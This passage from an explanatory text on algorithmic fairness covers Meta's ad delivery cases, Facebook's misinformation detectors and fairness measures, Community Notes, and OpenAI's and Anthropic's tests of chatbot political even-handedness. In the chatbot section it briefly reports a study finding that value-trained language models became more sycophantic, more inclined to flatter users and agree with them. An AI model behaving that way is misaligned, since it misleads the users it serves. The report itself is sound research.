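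The Dutch institute treated the matter as one of equal access to employment. On that view, efficient delivery is not enough, because the law protects the woman who would have applied had she seen the ad. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organisation behind the complaint, told Anadolu Ajansı that someone's profile may suggest which ads they will click on, but does not show whether they are suited or qualified for a job. Bannor also said that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used sex, along with age, interests and location.

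The magazine comparison also leaves out how people come to see the ads. A woman who likes sport can buy the magazine and see the same ads as its male readers. On Facebook, she can't choose to join the audience for mechanics' jobs, and the transparent-picture experiment suggests that the software can predict whom an ad suits before anyone has reacted to it. Its predictions are also based on data from a world where most mechanics are men. If women rarely see ads for these jobs, they will rarely click on them, and a system that learns from clicks may then predict even less interest from women.

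One objection is that the regulators are asking Facebook to correct a pattern it didn't create. This is partly right, because an equal split would not make as many women as men want to repair cars. It would only make the women who do as likely as men to find out about a vacancy. The employer would pay for the extra views, or Meta could share the cost by charging less for them.

Meta rejected the French decision. The three-month deadline passed in early 2026, but when Anadolu Ajansı reported on the cases in October, it mentioned neither a change to the algorithm nor a penalty. That month, European standards bodies invited public comment on a draft standard for testing AI systems for bias. The draft would require a developer to choose a fairness measure, justify it and set limits on error before testing. Napolitano objects that the people affected would have no right to know which measure the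 developer chose. She points out that the Facebook case became known only because a campaign group investigated.

### Political advertisements

Delivery can also separate people by their politics. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers spent more than $13,000 on political ads. They targeted audiences of different political leanings separately, with the same budgets and at the same time, to measure how many views went to each side. The content of an ad alone could significantly change which side saw it. Neutral political ads reached a fairly balanced audience that was 47% Democrats. Facebook also delivered some ads differently even though they looked identical to users, which again suggests that its software judged the ads in advance.

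The researchers did not find this skew among people who had donated to campaigns. Where it does occur, the auction formula makes it more expensive for a campaign to reach the other side. If Facebook estimates that Republicans are half as likely as Democrats to click on a Democrat's ad, the campaign has to bid about twice as much to compete for Republicans. This may suit a politician who wants to rally supporters, but one who wants to change minds pays more for each person, and voters hear less from politicians they don't already agree with.

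This no longer happens on Meta's platforms in the European Union, because Meta has stopped running political ads there. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to a new regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which Meta says has "unworkable requirements" and creates legal uncertainty. The ban took effect on 6 October 2025 and also covers ads about social issues. Politicians can still post for free, but Meta had described paid ads as a cost-effective way for candidates to reach voters. A little-known candidate with few followers probably loses more from the ban than a famous one.

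Meta still sells political ads in the United States. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* that the company planned to limit campaign ads in the week before the November midterms. Meta's targeting restrictions for housing and job ads do not apply to political ads, and neither did the VRS. An American campaign can therefore choose its audience more narrowly than a landlord can, and Facebook can deliver the campaign's ads disproportionately to one party's voters.

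## Facebook's misinformation detectors: fairness between political groups

After the 2016 American election, Facebook hired outside fact-checkers and built models to find posts for them to check. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes some of the signals the models used, such as whether a page had shared false news before and whether people commenting on a post seemed to disbelieve it. The models used these signals to predict how likely a fact-checker was to call the post false. If a fact-checker called the post false, Facebook showed it lower in people's feeds.

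The model's target variable was therefore a fact-checker's verdict, which is a proxy for whether a post is false. If conservatives post more of what fact-checkers call false, a model like this will flag more of their posts. People inside Facebook disagreed about whether that would be unfair.

### Values first, measurement second

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe a method that Facebook staff developed for such questions. Their main example is a system that removes bullying. At the *product* level, they ask whether the system's goals are fair, for instance whether software should delete posts before a person reviews them. At the *policy* level, they ask whether the rules are fair, including what counts as bullying and whether the victim's race or religion matters. At the *implementation* level, they ask whether models and human reviewers apply those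 rules to everyone as intended.

They want the company to settle the product and policy questions first, with advice from experts and from people who have experienced the harm. Engineers can then measure whether the system does what the company decided.

The most important decision to pass on to the engineers is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, a number written here as *c*. By the same reasoning as the bank's rule for lending, the system should act on a case when the probability that it is real is above 1/(1 + *c*). If a spam filter's owner thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam, *c* is 0.1, and the filter should act only when the probability that a message is spam is above about 91%.

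The paper illustrates the rule with a doctor deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients by risk but can't tell who has cancer. If an untreated cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, the threshold for treatment is a risk of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, for both women and men.

| Chance of cancer | Women (with cancer) | Men (with cancer) | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
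| 1 in 10 | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | No |
| 1 in 6 | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | No |
| 1 in 4 | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Yes |
| Missed cancers | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | |

The doctor misses a much larger share of the men's cancers because more of the men with cancer are in the low-risk categories. The doctor could bring the rates close together by not treating women with a 1 in 4 risk, and would then miss 4 of the women's 9 cancers, or 44%. Six women would avoid needless chemotherapy, but two more would have untreated cancer, which the doctor considers as bad as eight needless treatments, and no man would be better off. Treating men with a 1 in 6 risk instead would catch two more cancers, but ten healthy men would have chemotherapy, so by the doctor's weighting that would also do more harm than good.

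This is the main reason Bakalar and colleagues reject equal error rates as a starting point. They do allow different thresholds when the harms differ. If the cancer killed women faster than it killed men, the doctor should start treating women at a lower level of risk than men, although that would widen the gap in missed cases.

Their other objections apply more directly to social media. Equalising error rates would usually mean a more lenient threshold for the group that posts more bullying, as if bullying from that group did less harm. Harmless messages like "Happy birthday!" also lower a group's false positive rate, even if the system treats the group's borderline posts no better. Needless arrests could have the same effect in Broward County. Harassers could exploit a promise of equal false negative rates by posting large amounts of crude abuse that the system easily catches. The system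 would then miss a smaller share of their group's abuse, and would have to become more lenient towards their other posts to keep the rates equal.

The cancer argument is weaker when applied to posts. Both kinds of error harm the patient, but a wrongly deleted post mainly harms its author, while a missed insult harms its readers. A more lenient threshold for one group would therefore help that group's innocent authors but harm readers. Bakalar and colleagues say that a platform has to choose whose harms to put first.

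Their choice of measure is also a value judgement, although they place it at the implementation level. Comparing thresholds suits someone who wants to minimise total harm, as weighted by *c*, while comparing error rates suits someone who thinks all innocent people should face the same risk of a mistake. The method therefore separates many, but not all, of the value questions from the measurements.

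### How to find a reviewer's hidden threshold

Many systems have no stated value of *c*, so Bakalar and colleagues also infer it from decisions. A hospital that treats women whose risk of cancer is at least 1 in 4 and men whose risk is at least 1 in 6 is acting as if a missed cancer were three times as bad as needless treatment for women and five times as bad for men. If nobody intended that difference, the hospital should look for the cause.

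Engineers can test a model by checking posts that score close to its cut-off. If 70% of these posts from one group break the rules, but only 50% of those from another do, the model requires stronger evidence to act against the first group.

Human reviewers don't give scores, so the team uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. The theory assumes that reviewers form an impression of how strongly a post breaks the rules, and mark the post if that impression passes their own cut-off. It also assumes that impressions of harmless and harmful posts follow two separate bell curves with the same spread. The team treats an expert's verdicts on a sample of posts as the right answers.

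The reviewer's false positive rate shows where the cut-off lies on the harmless curve, and the false negative rate then shows how far apart the curves are:

*t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and *d* = *t* − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

Here *t* is the cut-off, *d* is the distance between the curves, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it. If a share *φ* of all posts break the rules, the reviewer is acting as if

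*c* = (1 − *φ*)/*φ* × exp(−*t* × *d* + *d*²/2).

Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 10% of harmless posts and miss 20% of harmful ones, for both group A and group B. That gives a *t* of 1.28 and a *d* of 2.12. If 10% of A's posts and 20% of B's break the rules, *c* is 5.6 for A and 2.5 for B. The reviewers are then stricter with A, even though their error rates are the same for both groups, because they act against A's posts that are at least 15% likely to break the rules, but only against B's posts that are at least 29% likely to.

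The calculation will be wrong if impressions don't follow two such curves, for example because some posts are clearly harmless, some clearly harmful and some ambiguous. It also can't show whether reviewers make many mistakes because the posts are hard or because they are careless about a particular group. The most serious limitation for misinformation is that the method treats the expert as correct. If fact-checkers were biased against conservatives, a reviewer who always agreed with them would appear unbiased.

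### The dispute inside Facebook

Facebook had been developing Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring bias, since 2018. It lets engineers compare a model's accuracy for different groups of users. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an MIT Technology Review investigation, Hao (2021) reports that the tool came with guidelines and four definitions of fairness for engineers to choose from.

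According to a case study in the guidelines, if either conservatives or liberals post a greater share of misinformation, "as judged by public consensus", a fair model should flag a greater share of that group's posts.

Hao reports that members of Facebook's policy team took the opposite view, that a fair misinformation detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. The team worked for Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice-president for global policy and its highest-ranking Republican. After Republicans began complaining of bias in 2016, the team checked how detectors affected users who engaged with conservative pages and groups. According to Hao, it stopped models that affected conservatives more. A former researcher told Hao that the team once refused to let researchers launch a detector for false medical claims that had made anti-vaccine campaigns noticeably less visible. The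 team wanted them to first remove the difference between its effects on conservatives and liberals, which the former researcher said would have made the model useless.

A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern. He said that similar cases reported by the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* were individual instances that had been "mischaracterized", and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. The story of the blocked detector therefore rests largely on one unnamed researcher's account. The magazine corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had used Fairness Flow himself, but maintained that members of his team had asked for changes that contradicted the tool's guidelines.

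Many of these incidents took place before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the policy staff weren't necessarily ignoring existing advice. But the advice wouldn't have bound them anyway. Hao found that fairness testing was "largely optional". None of the teams that worked directly on the news feed or advertising had to do it, and nobody enforced the guidelines on which definition of fairness to use.

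Hao also argues that Facebook concentrated on bias because work on misinformation and polarisation threatened its growth. Facebook replied that it had set up its Responsible AI team "because it was the right thing to do". VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* reports that later that month Facebook published a description of Fairness Flow, in which it disputed Hao's claim that the team's work was essentially irrelevant to those larger problems.

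Kaplan's staff worked on policy, which is one of the places where Bakalar and colleagues think value judgements belong. The 2021 method doesn't settle who was entitled to decide, but it would have required the staff to make their judgement explicit. If conservatives do post more falsehoods, demanding equal effects implies that a false post does less harm when it comes from a conservative, or that wrongly flagging a conservative does more harm. Policy staff might have found either position hard to defend in writing.

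### What equal flagging would do

An invented example shows the drawback of a detector that affects political groups equally. Groups A and B each post 10,000 items, including 800 false items from A and 400 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Flags that are correct | 600 (75%) | 300 (75%) |
| False items caught | 600 of 800 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Accurate items wrongly flagged | 200 of 9,200 (2.2%) | 100 of 9,600 (1.0%) |

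The detector flags twice as many of A's posts, but the share of flags that are correct and the share of false posts caught are the same for both groups. Suppose policy staff require equal numbers of flags. If the detector flags 400 posts from each group, it can catch at most half of A's false posts, even if every flag is correct. If it flags 800 from each, at least 400 of the flags on B's posts must be wrong, because B posted only 400 false items. The number of accurate posts wrongly flagged would rise by at least 300.

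Members of group A still have a reasonable complaint. An accurate post from A is about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from B. A careful conservative could object for the same reason as a Black defendant who would not reoffend. As in the COMPAS dispute, different base rates prevent an imperfect detector from satisfying every measure of fairness. The complaint is less serious here because a wrong flag usually means losing some readers rather than losing one's freedom, but following Facebook's guidelines doesn't resolve it.

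The example also assumes that the two groups post different amounts of misinformation. If they posted equal amounts, Kaplan's staff would have been right to investigate a detector that flagged A twice as often.

### Whether one side shares more falsehoods

Two large studies of Twitter, now called X, found such a difference. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

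The researchers then looked at which news sites these people had linked to before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, and collected ratings from ordinary Americans. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) reports that, by both sets of ratings, people in the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The team found similar associations in seven other datasets covering people from 16 countries.

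These results show that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove bias. The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account, so they couldn't rule out bias either. People who share political hashtags also differ from the general public, so the study is weak evidence about the average conservative or liberal.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied judgements about individual posts. They used X's Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The researchers collected 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

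| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

Of the 19,569 notes that volunteers rated helpful, 2.3 times as many were on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats. The imbalance was largest for health, where Republicans had written 81.9% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest for the economy, at 63.7%. The imbalance was not because Republicans posted more overall, since Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394.

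Another possible explanation is that left-leaning volunteers looked harder for Republican mistakes. That could inflate the number of notes proposed on Republican posts, and requiring agreement between opponents wouldn't recover false Democratic posts that nobody had examined. But a larger share of the notes on Republican posts won agreement, when a smaller share should have if volunteers had been attacking those posts on weak grounds. This supports the researchers' view that the makeup of the volunteers doesn't explain the result.

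The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. It fell to 1.7 when the researchers used only one of their methods to identify people's parties. The pattern may also be partly specific to the United States. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found that mainstream conservative politicians in Germany and Britain shared only slightly lower-quality information than their left-wing counterparts, and that the gap was not growing. A fair detector could therefore need to flag the two sides in quite different proportions in different countries. If a company applied the same threshold to everyone, it would not have to set those proportions in advance and keep revising them.

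### Whether "misinformation" is a fair label

Conservatives can object that all this depends on who decides what counts as misinformation. *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, notes that such a vague and contested category could easily disguise bias against particular opinions. The objection has some force against Facebook's detectors, since they were trained on the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

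Fact-checkers could introduce bias through their choice of what to check as well as through their verdicts. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined statements checked by two major American organisations. Among those mentioning politicians, the false ones were more likely to favour Republicans and the true ones to favour Democrats. This could be because more falsehoods favour Republicans or because fact-checkers look for such falsehoods more often, and it is impossible to tell which from the checked statements alone.

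Mosleh and colleagues addressed the concern about biased judges by asking a politically balanced group of 970 Republicans and Democrats to rate the news sites. The Trump group still shared more links to untrustworthy sites, even when the analysis used only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced group also gave relatively high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, so it did not simply penalise right-leaning outlets. These results make it hard to attribute the whole difference to left-leaning judges.

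Balanced panels answer only part of the objection. The 970 people judged sites rather than posts, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. Republicans and Democrats can also agree and both be wrong, especially about a technical question such as whether a vaccine is safe. The "public consensus" in Facebook's guidelines has the same weakness, because a true but unpopular claim would count as misinformation.

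Members of a panel may also agree that a post is false but disagree about what a platform should do about it. Two people may both disbelieve a rumour about a vaccine, but one may want Facebook to hide it while the other wants people to judge for themselves. Better judges of truth won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about *c*.

### The end of American fact-checking

In January 2025 Kaplan, by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta said that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and had ended up checking too much, according to PBS's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with Community Notes*.

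Meta also told the teams responsible for ranking posts to stop penalising misinformation. Platformer reports that, according to Meta's own analyses, its detectors could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Meta had in effect set *c* to zero for ranking, since an American post would no longer lose reach however likely it was to be false. Meta still removes some falsehoods, such as those likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with an election.

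The replacement is a version of X's Community Notes. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes the system. Volunteers write notes, which must link to a source, and others rate them. An algorithm uses past ratings to identify raters who usually disagree with each other, and Meta publishes a note when enough of them find it helpful. The post keeps its reach, and its author isn't penalized. Volunteers can also add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, both of which had been exempt from fact-checking.

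This changes which errors the system makes. A false claim that one party strongly believes is unlikely to get a note, because the note needs support from both sides. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data from X, concludes that the features that make notes credible also limit their use against polarising content. A wrong note does less damage than a wrong demotion, so under the rule 1/(1 + *c*) Meta would have a reason to add notes on weaker evidence, but it requires broad agreement. The Oversight Board points out that a strict requirement may protect the quality of notes and people's trust in them, which is a reasonable defence if the notes that never appear are mostly poor.

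The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. In 74% of cases, X never showed those notes to users. Another study found that only 8.3% of proposed notes were published, after an average of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have usually seen it. Most notes go unpublished because too few people rate them, and software that writes more notes won't solve that. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that volunteers rated 18.0% of AI-written notes on X as helpful, compared with 8.9% of human ones, but that the vast majority of both kinds never received enough ratings.

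Less is known about Meta's own notes. By September 2025 its users had written 15,000 notes and Meta had published 900 of them, according to the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025). A year later Meta announced that it had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only about one note for every 28 contributors, and that one can tell little from such totals about whether the notes work.

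Meta's Community Notes seem to cover few of the claims that professional fact-checkers consider important. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labelled under the old programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sides may be right, since volunteers can write many notes without covering the posts that AFP would choose.

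The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the vote. About a quarter were about American politics, and some corrected elected officials, whom fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. But many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

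Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's oversight board wants the company to keep professional fact-checkers there as well. One reason to keep them is that volunteers on X often cite fact-checkers' work in their notes, so closing fact-checking organisations could make the notes worse.

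With notes, Meta largely stops judging posts by the opinions of a professional group. If its aim was to affect conservatives and liberals equally, though, the evidence from X suggests that notes will fail, because volunteers from both sides there still flagged Republicans more. As of November 2026, outsiders could not properly run the same test on Meta's notes, because Meta published only the successful notes from the previous 24 hours. It had told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, including rejected notes and how people rated them.

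## Chatbots and politics: how even-handedness is measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. People ask chatbots about immigration, abortion and whom to vote for. Many of these questions have no answer that everyone accepts, so developers can't always mark a chatbot's replies right or wrong. They test instead for even-handedness, which roughly means treating opposing views alike. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published quite different tests for it five weeks apart in late 2025.

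### Where a leaning comes from

A model can pick up a political leaning from its training text without anyone intending it. If the text contains more arguments for one side, or better ones, the model will probably argue that side more fluently.

Developers then train the model on ratings. A person or another model compares two answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If the raters tend to find one political side's vocabulary more polite, the model can learn to use that vocabulary, even though nobody asked the raters about politics.

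Developers also write instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the written "traits" that the company has rewarded Claude for showing in training. According to one, nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. According to another, it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their own perspectives. A teacher who thinks good conversation should unsettle people would have written a different trait. Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation.

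Refusals can create a slant too. A chatbot that jokes about one party's leader but declines to joke about the other's treats the parties differently, even if its other answers are fair.

Google made a value choice when it corrected its image generator for stereotypes. Image generators often draw most doctors as white men, for instance, and Google had adjusted its own to show a wider range of people. In early 2024 it drew America's founding fathers and Nazi soldiers as Black, as Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) recounts. Google had applied the same correction to requests for "a doctor" and requests for a particular historical group. Showing a range of people as doctors rests on the same kind of judgement as Google's decision to show more women in its search results for "CEO", whereas a picture of a particular historical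 group can be factually wrong.

Training a model to express one value can also change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had a model list the values expressed in each answer from four public collections of rated answers. They chose 15 values, including fairness, honesty and open-mindedness. For each value, they kept the pairs of answers in which only one expressed it and trained models to prefer that answer, even if the original rater had preferred the other. They did this with eight versions of three openly available models, then had the models write about 212 political issues, including cryptocurrency regulation and fascism.

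Training the models in one value made them express related values more often, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training in positive values also made them safer. But training in any of the 15 values made the models more humanlike in their language, more validating and more sycophantic (inclined to flatter users and agree with them). A developer who trains a chatbot to be fair or open-minded may therefore also make it more likely to endorse a user's existing political beliefs.

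The study did not measure political slant directly, and its labels were imperfect. Human checkers found the intended value in about 77% of the answers they examined, but the figure was only 69% for answers chosen for fairness and 38% for those chosen for empathy. The models were also small, so the effects may differ in the much larger models behind leading chatbots.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions of a question, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. For immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", while the most conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

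A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts
- repeating and amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- emphasising one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. In OpenAI's view, a model may match the user's tone, but its facts, reasoning and coverage should stay the same whichever way the question leans.

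Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero either. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did.

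OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, and most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, up to 1% of political answers could show bias. The test also leaves out answers based on web searches, where a slant could come from the choice of sources.

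### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's test compares a chatbot's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts, made by applying nine kinds of task to 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for an essay arguing for the Democrats' health-care policy and a request for one arguing for the Republicans'. Other tasks include telling a funny story and evaluating evidence.

In Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers by choosing one of three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. The grader looks for evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, originality in creative writing, and accuracy and clarity in explanations.

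| Model | Developer | Tested with its system prompt? | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time, and Grok 4 almost never did.

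The even-handedness score doesn't measure which side a model favors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, which means it fell short on about 81 of the 1,350 pairs. It would get the same score if the left-wing request got the better answer in 40 of those pairs and the right-wing request in 41, which would look like noise, or if the same side got the better answer in all 81, which would be a small but consistent bias.

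OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own standard, built their own test and used their own model as the grader. OpenAI tested only its own models. Anthropic compared Claude with rivals after training Claude to be even-handed in the way the test measures, and it ran GPT-5 and Gemini without the system prompts that might have helped them. But Gemini came first, so the test does not simply favour Claude.

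Anthropic also compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with others. In a sample of pairs, GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. But both graders called most pairs even-handed, so they would often have agreed by chance. Anthropic's chance-corrected figure of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, implies about 82% agreement by chance alone. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had requested. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as equal treatment.

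### How one question can separate the tests

Suppose one person asks a chatbot why greedy employers oppose a higher minimum wage, and another asks why ignorant politicians keep raising it. The chatbot agrees with both in an angry tone and argues each case in equal detail and with equally good evidence. The pair should pass Anthropic's main measure because the answers are similarly helpful. OpenAI's grader should mark both answers down for amplifying the user's slant and leaving out the other side.

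A different chatbot calmly explains both sides to each person, but cites six studies for the first person and writes only three sentences for the second. Neither answer is slanted when read alone, so both could pass OpenAI's test. Anthropic's grader would probably rate the longer answer higher, and the pair would fail.

Choosing between the tests is also a value judgement. OpenAI's suits someone who worries most about chatbots that inflame their users, while Anthropic's suits someone who worries that one political side will get worse help. A developer could run both, but would still have to decide which result matters more when they conflict. A request for a one-sided speech for a politician, for example, is normal, but a chatbot can't fulfil it well if it has to keep presenting the other side. OpenAI therefore accepts one-sided answers when the user asks for them.

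Both tests are also narrow. They focus on American politics, and Anthropic's uses only one short prompt and one answer at a time. A user who argues with a chatbot for an hour might get it to take a side it avoided in its first reply. Developers have since replaced the models both companies tested, so the methods now matter more than the scores.

### Measurements from outside the companies

According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the resulting answers. The slant that users noticed therefore came partly from how the models presented their answers, which developers can change easily.

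This is useful evidence because the judges were people chatbots are supposed to serve, not a model built by one of the companies. But perceived slant can differ from actual slant. If a chatbot correctly says that a popular claim is false, people who believe the claim may see the answer as biased. Users might also trust an answer that sounds balanced but leaves out an important fact.

Other outsiders use questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which score a model on economic and social scales by whether it agrees with short statements. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* pointed out that models from the same company can get very different scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was then the furthest left on both scales, while its older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. The commenter also asked whether a model that scored exactly in the middle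 would be neutral or biased towards centrism.

OpenAI objects that these questionnaires cover only a small part of everyday use. Few people ask a chatbot to tick "strongly agree", and a model that leans left on a questionnaire may still write a good conservative essay. But a questionnaire can reveal a tendency that instructions normally hide, and which could reappear when a business gives the same model different instructions.

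### When balance conflicts with accuracy

Equal treatment of two sides can mislead people when the evidence favours one of them. Suppose one prompt in a test asks for research supporting the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, and a paired prompt asks for research contradicting it. An accurate model will give much stronger evidence in the second answer. A grader looking for answers of similar quality may count that difference as bias, and a model could pass by exaggerating the weak studies.

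This could affect the scores noticeably. If the evidence clearly favoured one side on nine of 150 topics, and the grader marked down every honest answer on them, an otherwise perfect model would score 94%. The four highest scores in Anthropic's test are between 94% and 97%, so ranking those models by their scores would make little sense.

Both companies try to avoid the problem by limiting where balance applies. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate" views exist. Someone then has to decide which disputes qualify. It often helps to separate the factual part of a question from the rest. For example, economists can study whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and a chatbot can report how strong the evidence is. Whether better pay would justify losing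 some jobs is a question of values, and there the chatbot can explain what each side cares about.

A chatbot that applies the same standard of evidence to every claim may still contradict one party more often than the other, just as a misinformation detector can flag one party more often without being stricter towards it. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal effects on both parties will call this difference bias.

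Other political questions, such as how to register to vote, have definite answers, and an even-handedness test would not detect a chatbot that gave supporters of both parties the same wrong registration deadline. The results can also depend on how people reach the model. Anthropic ran its 2025 test with the system prompt from its consumer app, and says that customers who build on Claude through the developer interface don't have to follow its standards for even-handedness. A good score for the app is therefore weak evidence that a campaign's or newspaper's chatbot running on the same model is even-handed.

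### Whether neutrality is possible

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief based on work by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, argues that developers can approximate political neutrality in AI but never fully achieve it, partly because people disagree about what neutrality is. An answer about public health insurance that seems centrist in the United States may seem right-wing in Britain. Training data, training methods and conversations with users also introduce slants, so a developer could not meet a definition of neutrality perfectly even if everyone agreed on it.

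Refusing to discuss a political topic isn't neutral either. If a chatbot won't discuss a proposed law, people who have just heard of the law lose a source of information, while people who already understand it lose little. Refusing may also help whichever side benefits from public ignorance.

Philosophers who reject the value-free ideal make a similar argument about models in general, and the same caution applies here. Even if no model can be perfectly neutral, some can come much closer than others. Llama 4 treated the two sides alike in 66% of pairs and Gemini in 97%, and a user on the disadvantaged side has good reason to care about the difference.

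The brief sets out eight techniques, which apply to a single answer, a whole system or the wider ecosystem of AI products. For a single answer, a developer might have the chatbot present several reasonable views. For a system, the developer could publish the instructions that shape its answers. Across the ecosystem, people could choose between chatbots with different leanings, as they do between newspapers. This doesn't require any chatbot to be neutral, but it works badly if everyone picks the chatbot that agrees with them, or if an employer or public agency picks one for everybody. The brief calls for research into which techniques developers already use, which are feasible and which users value.

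### The American order against "woke AI"

The United States government has tried to require neutrality in the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), an order issued on 23 July 2025, sets out "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" as principles for models bought by federal agencies. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI, and alludes to Google's image generator.

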